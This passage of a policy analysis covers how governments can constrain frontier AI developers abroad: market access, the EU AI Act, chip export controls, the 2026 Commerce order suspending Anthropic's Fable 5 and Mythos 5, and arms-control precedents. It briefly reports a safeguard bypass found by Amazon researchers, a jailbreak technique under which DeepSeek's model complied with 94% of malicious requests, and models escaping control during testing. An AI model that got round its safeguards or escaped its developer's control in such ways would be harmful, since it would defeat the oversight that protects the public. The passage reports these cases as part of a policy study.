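Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to block a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

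China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, apply to services offered to the public in China. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Services must also uphold "core socialist values". The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese safety framework from September 2025 discusses losing control of AI, but it isn't binding.

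| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest measure against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force, with full powers since August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, or recall of the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
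| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Suspension of the service |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Up to $1 million per day |
| Senate draft | In negotiation in September, with no published text | Blocking a release |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, under revision | Blocking a model through a federal court |

The governments with the most power over frontier projects are therefore also the ones that are racing. The Senate draft, for example, would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the draft passed, American officials could hold back these three companies, but they couldn't stop Moonshot from releasing a model in China. The EU has less to lose from strict rules because it has only one developer near the frontier, but most of the projects it wants to regulate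 are out of its reach.

### Leaving the market

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can stop doing business there. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) studies how companies and governments use such options against each other. In a summary of the same research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, and a company can respond by withdrawing. Google and Meta left China rather than follow its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe.

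To see how much pressure a market can exert, suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, which makes its maximum fine €600 million, and its European business is worth €3 billion a year.

| Cost of obeying the rule | If the developer obeys | If it disobeys and pays the fine | If it leaves Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.2 billion | **€2.8 billion** | €2.4 billion | 0 |
| €1 billion | €2 billion | **€2.4 billion** | 0 |
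| €4 billion | −€1 billion | **€2.4 billion** | 0 |

The developer obeys the cheap rule, but it would rather pay the fine than obey either of the others. If the Commission can also ban the model, the developer can't keep its European business by paying the fine, so it will obey the rule that costs €1 billion. It still won't obey the one that costs €4 billion, because leaving Europe would cost it less.

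A country can't use market access to impose a rule that costs a developer more than the market is worth. This is a serious limit when developers are racing each other. A security standard or a set of tests might cost much less than the European market is worth, but a rule that made a developer fall behind its rivals could easily cost more, if the developer expects the winner to take most of the world's business. Leaving Europe would also hurt the developer in the race, though, because European customers help to pay for the next training run.

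Withdrawal also protects a country from some dangers better than others. Removing a chatbot from the European market makes Europeans safer if the chatbot mistreats its users, but a model that nobody can buy in Europe could still harm people there if someone uses it for a cyberattack or it escapes its developer's control.

### Moving elsewhere

Regulatory arbitrage means exploiting differences between countries' rules, for instance by moving work to wherever the rules are weakest. A developer can't escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to anyone selling in the EU. Moving would be a better way to avoid rules on training and research, which don't depend on where the customers are.

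Lancieri argues that governments face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If they tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit those differences. If each government insists on its own rules for everyone who does business there, companies may have to build a separate product for each market or abandon some markets. Common rules would avoid both problems, but governments struggle to agree on them when they see AI as a matter of national security.

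Companies may benefit from arbitrage without moving, because a government that fears losing its AI industry can weaken its rules in advance. This is another version of the race to the bottom, in which governments rather than companies lower their standards. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. They also think Mistral partly succeeded in bending European rules to suit its interests.

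### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can also keep its best model to itself. It could use the model to write code or do AI research, and sell only weaker models to the public.

The EU's AI Act covers some internal uses of AI models. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if the developer uses it in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a European service could therefore be covered, but one that only speeds up research in California probably isn't, unless the company later sells it.

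This is a large gap, because a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it, as the escapes during testing showed. The developer's home government is better placed to fill it. SB 53 already requires developers to report on internal use, and the Great American AI Act would do so nationally. But if a Chinese developer kept a model private, American and European rules would give officials little chance of finding out about it.

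### Open weights and recall

A recall achieves much less once a model's weights are public, even if the developer cooperates. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Suppose the Commission decided that the model was too dangerous and ordered a recall:

1. Moonshot could shut down its own European service and remove the download. If it refused, the Commission could fine it, but would struggle to collect the money if Moonshot had no property in the EU.
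2. The Commission could put pressure on platforms and cloud companies that do business in Europe to stop offering the model.
3. People who had already downloaded it could continue to run it on their own machines and pass on copies. The Commission would have no list of who they were.

The AI Act applies to open-weight models. Developers that publish a model under a genuinely free licence are exempt from some duties, including the duty to appoint an EU representative, but not if the model has systemic risk. In practice, the Act depends on precautions the developer takes before publishing the weights. Someone who then retrains the model to remove its safeguards usually doesn't take on the developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for taking on those duties at one third of the original model's training compute, far more than removing safeguards is likely to need.

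Caputo and colleagues add that it's harder to hold an open-weight developer responsible for harm, because other people run and modify the model. They suggest that governments offer these developers free safety tests to draw them into the system. That might appeal to a company that wants foreign customers to trust its models, but it wouldn't stop a company determined to publish its weights.

If open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, a government that recalls a dangerous closed model may gain only a few months before anyone can download an equally capable one.

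### The Brussels effect

Supporters of strict European rules are more hopeful that a law can change what companies do abroad without being enforced there. When it's expensive to make different versions of a product, a company may follow its strictest major market's rules everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Apple, for example, switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.

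Bradford's explanation holds only if the regulator has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them. The rules must also concern something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and it must be difficult or expensive for a company to treat one market differently from the rest.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, and a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities or protects its weights from theft to satisfy the EU has also done so for everyone else. American developers that prepare safety documents for Europe can reuse much of the work in California. European rules could well spread in these areas, particularly since the leading American companies signed the code of practice.

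The other conditions hold less well. A company can release the same model later in Europe, or leave out some features there, without building a second model. It can also do its research and training outside Europe. The AI Office has limited capacity, and the US government is pushing against strict enforcement. Developers of open-weight models may have little European revenue to protect. And a company would be very unwilling to follow a rule everywhere if the rule slowed it down enough to lose the race.

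Lancieri and colleagues think the Brussels effect is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term. They expect countries to keep control of what they consider strategic, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where the benefits are clear. The drawbacks of fragmentation might eventually lead blocs of friendly countries to agree on common rules. The United States and its allies could form one bloc, but Chinese developers would remain outside it.

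## Can export controls constrain projects abroad?

Control over market access gives a government little leverage over a developer that doesn't need its customers. Export controls can still put pressure on that developer by cutting off something it needs. Since 2022, the United States has used them to keep the best AI chips out of China. In June 2026, it also applied them for 18 days to two models built by an American company.

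### Why the controls focus on chips

Very few companies can make the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia designs most of them, though Google and Amazon also design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, a very fast kind that comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

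All of these companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it. A country that wants to do without them has to replace Nvidia, TSMC, the memory makers and ASML.

Chips are also physical objects. The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track goods by serial number, inspect warehouses and visit buyers to check that the goods arrived. They can't do any of this with a model that people use over the internet.

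### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to certain countries. For AI chips, the main test since October 2023 has been *total processing performance*. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

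Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score under the export controls is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the limit of 4,800, so it needs an export licence. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because buyers could otherwise get the same computing power by joining up several smaller chips.

A seller can still export a chip above the limit if officials grant a licence. Their policy may be to presume refusal or to consider each sale on its merits, and a government can loosen its controls considerably by switching from the first policy to the second.

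The *foreign direct product rule* extends these controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines, even if the goods have never been in the United States. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Because TSMC uses American machines, it needs a US licence before it can deliver the chips.

This is a very broad claim of jurisdiction to prescribe. The rule works because TSMC can't easily do without American machines, software and customers, but a chipmaker that needed none of them could ignore it.

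BIS also controls exports by buyer. Its Entity List names organisations that can't receive controlled goods, and in many cases any American goods, without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, since 2020. The obvious way to get around the list is to set up a new company that isn't on it.

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.

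### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for powerful chips that also exchange data quickly with other chips, and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | New limits based on total processing performance |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, and about 140 additions to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule announced, with worldwide limits on chips and the first controls on model weights |
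| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule dropped |
| August 2025 | H20 sales to China allowed again, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for large rentals of chips in other countries |
| December 2026 | Three chip bills included in the House's final defence bill |

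Nvidia responded to the first rules, in 2022, by redesigning its chips. The rules restricted only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025. The 2023 rules covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 on their measure of processing performance, just below one of the lower limits of 2,400.

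The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was much more ambitious. It would have let close allies buy chips freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the ban on China. The limits were meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. The rule would also have required licences to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, the Commerce Department said it "would have stifled American innovation".

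The new administration then allowed more sales to China. BIS now considers sales of the H200 case by case. The chip scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit that stopped sales of the A100 and nearly seven times the H20's score. According to Lawfare, the analyst Chris McGuire thinks the safeguards in the January rule won't stop China's AI industry from closing the gap, and that the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips.

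Congress has tried to make some of these decisions itself. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. With White House support, Nvidia led a lobbying effort that got the act removed from that year's defence bill.

This year's attempt looks more likely to succeed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on course to pass three measures within days, as part of the annual defence bill:

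- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms for detecting smuggled chips.
- The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to get chipmaking equipment from foreign suppliers, such as ASML.

Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* summarises the last two measures for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for them. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, and the first of the two measures would write the January rule on the H200 into law, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), who sponsors it. China could therefore continue to receive some H200s.

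### Have the controls held China back?

They have probably had a large effect on Chinese computing power, but their effect on Chinese models is much less clear.

Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of stricter controls, cites a projection, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage can fall even if Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia is growing so quickly. These figures also don't compare the computing power of China and the United States, since Nvidia sells all over the world, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers use foreign chips as well as Huawei's.

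According to figures from Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity in total as China. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the ratio would be about 11 to 1 if the United States tightened its restrictions.

Chinese executives also seem to think the controls matter. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name a shortage of compute as one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. One executive said access to restricted American chips would likely have a "huge, really huge" impact. Anthropic competes with these developers and lobbies for the controls, so it has an interest in presenting them as effective. The executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, unless they hope to persuade Washington to sell them chips.

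The two countries' models are much closer, with China's roughly three to eight months behind. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls. Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might be about where they are now.

Anthropic argues that the controls have been very successful, and that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes and copying. This may be true, but it is hard to test, because supporters can treat a large American lead as proof that the controls work and a small one as proof that they need tightening. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it has a stake in the outcome, and no comparable policy has yet produced such a lead.

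### Smuggled chips

It is also hard to know how many chips reach China illegally. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range runs from too few chips to matter much to a country of China's size to enough to supply several of the world's largest training clusters at the time.

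Court cases suggest that a significant number of chips are smuggled to China. In one case, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. If each chip cost about $40,000, including its share of the server, the servers would contain roughly 60,000 chips.

In another case, a federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies. At a Senate hearing in early December, lawmakers asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. The Business Times reports that anger at Nvidia after the hearing helped the three bills in Congress.

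Prosecutions can deter American companies and anyone who wants to do business in the United States. They are less of a threat to a buyer in China, because American police can't arrest anyone there. Once the chips are inside a Chinese data centre, the United States can't take them back.

### Renting chips and copying models

Chinese developers can also rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia. This was legal for years because American controls applied to chip sales and not to remote use. The licence requirement of November 2026 covers only large rentals. To enforce it, officials must identify the real customer, whom an intermediary may try to hide.

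Another way to make up for a shortage of compute is *distillation*, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google object when competitors distill their models without permission, and Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so.

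Distillation weakens export controls because foreign developers can train their models on the answers of American models, and so gain part of the benefit of American compute. An American developer can ban suspicious accounts, but it can't stop selling answers altogether, since that is its business. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill against the practice, but such a law would be hard to enforce in China.

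A developer that uses distillation still needs chips, both to train on the answers it has collected and to run the finished model for its customers. A project that relies on copying will also find it easier to follow the leader than to overtake it. Anthropic calls distillation important to Chinese progress but offers no measurement of how many months it saves.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

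Until 2026, the AI controls that BIS enforced applied almost entirely to hardware. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to restrict access to particular frontier models, apparently for the first time.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

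On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they were, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported.

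Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had only about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber-weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair process set out in law.

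Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether open-weight models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access.

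Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but Lutnick had published no criteria by which outsiders could judge.

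### How the order ended

The government withdrew the order in two stages. In a letter of 26 June obtained by the Washington Examiner, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (*US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). The exemption included foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic. It didn't cover Fable 5, which stayed offline.

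On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In the letter, which Baran (2026) quotes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he justified the decision by citing Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. He also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Anthropic confirmed the same day that the controls had been lifted, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

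In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks risky requests. It says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards.

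The order therefore did lead to extra precautions, but Commerce could get them because Anthropic is in the United States and wanted its models back online. The same letter from Lutnick to Moonshot would not stop anyone from using Kimi.

### Is access to a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers on which the order rested. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an export might go to military intelligence in certain countries.

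Both powers concern exports, and it isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer while the model's weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

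American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, this counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. But the company must release the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count. On this reading, the order might have been valid for employees who worked directly with the weights, but not for ordinary users.

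Commerce could reply that access to a model is almost as good as possessing it, since a foreign rival can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities from its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code isn't a controlled release despite that risk, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

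Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for using a controlled cyber-weapon might themselves be an export. That could justify blocking particular answers, and perhaps the whole model if its safeguards were bad enough. But Lutnick restricted the models, not a category of answers, and didn't identify the controlled items the models might help someone build.

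The order was also much broader than the military intelligence rule, one of its legal bases. That rule applies to specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered everyone who wasn't a US citizen or permanent resident, including people in Britain and Canada.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. The House seemed to think that BIS lacked this power under existing law, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

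Anthropic decided to negotiate instead of going to court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The dispute was still unsettled on 31 July, when the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, set out several ways lawmakers could respond, MeriTalk reported.

The order also had drawbacks for American AI. Non-American customers learned that Washington could cut them off from a leading model within hours. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and was dismayed that the same government was willing to let China buy advanced chips (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In the same article, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American companies would decide to go home. Their departure could strengthen the foreign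 projects that export controls are supposed to slow.

### Buying time

The main argument for chip controls is that they give the United States more time. Anthropic argues that a longer American lead would reduce the pressure to skip safety tests and keep rules weak.

Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Every sale that Nvidia loses is a potential sale for Huawei, and Huawei can spend the money on better chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued for looser controls, partly because he wants Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. The critics' argument has some support. Meituan has trained a strong model without Nvidia chips, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it.

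Supporters of the controls can reasonably reply that China would probably have sought independence in chips anyway, since it was already spending heavily on them before 2022 under plans such as Made in China 2025. Its chipmakers also lack extreme-ultraviolet machines and can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory. The 2026 and 2027 forecasts for Huawei suggest that substitutes aren't arriving quickly enough to make up for the chips China can't buy. The critics could still prove right over ten or fifteen years, so the controls are most useful to people who think the most dangerous period of AI development will come soon.

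Controls may also give the United States something to bargain with. In autumn 2025, Washington extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on the Entity List, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. The episode shows that export controls can be part of a deal, but also that China controls supplies it can use as leverage.

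A government can only trade away a restriction that it is prepared to lift. Many supporters of chip controls regard them as a permanent security measure and would see a deal as a concession to a rival. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed him over his dealings with Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described this as part of a heated debate on the controls. If Congress writes the controls into law, a president will have less to offer.

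### Making cooperation harder

Anthropic expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the United States has a large lead. Others fear that China will see the controls as an attempt to keep it weak and become less willing to accept American proposals on AI. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The statement doesn't prove that Beijing would have cooperated without the bills, and Trump and Xi still met two months later.

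In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the hostility between the two sides, up to a maximum of 1.

| Situation | Lead | Hostility | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls widen the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Controls widen the lead and increase hostility | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

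In this example, controls halve the risk if they only slow the rival down, but increase it if they also make the two sides much more hostile. They reduce risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so we can't use the model to determine whether controls reduce the risk in their case.

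This analysis may also be too favourable to export controls, because it treats the leading country as a single team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are racing one another. A chip ban may put Anthropic further ahead of Moonshot, but it doesn't give Anthropic more time before OpenAI catches up.

### Slower, but not safer

Export controls can slow a foreign project, but they can't make it safer. Refusing to sell chips to a Chinese developer doesn't oblige it to test its models, protect the weights or report accidents. The developer will have less compute, and can decide for itself which work to cut.

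A project abroad that is short of chips might well give up safety work. In Gan's model, safety research uses compute that a lab could have spent on making its AI more capable, and a lab short of chips has a stronger reason to cut that research. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Neither result comes from real AI companies, but both suggest that a project under pressure to catch up could become less careful.

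The safety record of Chinese developers under the controls is not encouraging. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results of safety evaluations by 2025. In tests by CAISI, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures show that several years of restrictions hadn't brought the labs up to American standards, but they don't show that the controls made Chinese models less safe, since nobody can observe the same labs without them.

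The United States could try to use chips as a reward instead. It could offer licences to foreign developers that agreed to a safety floor, and stop deliveries if they broke their promise. This would give a foreign project a reason to be careful, much as Anthropic had a reason to strengthen its safeguards in June. But American officials would need a way to check what the developer was doing in its data centres, and a Chinese developer would need its government's permission to let them look. Even then, a developer that already had enough chips for its next model could stop cooperating, and the United States couldn't switch those chips off.

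## What do arms control and earlier export regimes show?

Governments have been trying to control dangerous technology in other countries since the 1940s, through treaties with their rivals and embargoes against them. These attempts are the best available evidence on whether common rules can hold across borders, although none dealt with a technology quite like AI, which private companies improve every few months.

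### Nuclear material and the IAEA

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to build them and gets access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that these members keep their promise, under a system called safeguards.

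The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant reports how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors compare its reports with their own measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships out 190 kg and has 307 kg left at the end. It should have 310 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The IAEA judges whether such a gap matters by comparing it with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. Its estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for the low-enriched uranium that most power stations use. Inspectors have to notice missing material sooner when this time is shorter.

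Keeping accurate records of nuclear material gets harder as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, and seals that reveal whether anyone has opened a container.

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for a decade, even though it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) explains that the agency checked only the materials and buildings Iraq had declared. Much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Iraq also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had intended to seize the country's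 highly enriched uranium after a routine inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. The Gulf War interrupted them.

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any person, document or place. The inspectors still needed until early 1994 to destroy or remove the banned materials and equipment, a job the council had expected to take 45 days. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. In March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The agency was right, but the United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

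Inspectors in North Korea quickly found a problem, but finding it did little to stop the country's nuclear program. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspections began in 1992 and soon showed that the country's nuclear waste didn't match the plutonium it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspicious sites. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council, which called on it to comply. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium plants from 1994 until December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and reported its first nuclear test in October 2006.

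Still, the NPT has a good record overall. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because many countries did without the bomb under the protection of a nuclear ally.

Nuclear inspectors have the least access in countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA checked only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers that year. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it checked only the items their agreements cover. Under an AI agreement on this model, inspectors would check Brazil's data centres thoroughly but hardly check those of the United States and China.

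Negotiators could try to define a significant quantity for AI. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 32,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 would be more than four significant quantities, if they were all as good as H100s. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold because the physics doesn't change. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so an AI limit would need regular revision.

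### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did before it. In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Tucker blames the lack of enforcement for the convention's failure to prevent systematic violations by the Soviet Union and others.

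The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates its decision to build a large new programme to between 1969 and 1971. The programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier or harder to treat, and much of it operated under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. At its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and research centres. Western governments learned the details only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russian officials have since resumed denying it.

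American disarmament did nothing to discourage the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists watched as the army destroyed its stocks. When Soviet officials visited the former weapons laboratories in 1972, their leader complained that the tour was superficial. Soviet scientists later recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB claimed that the United States was still making biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false, but others in the government had no way to check.

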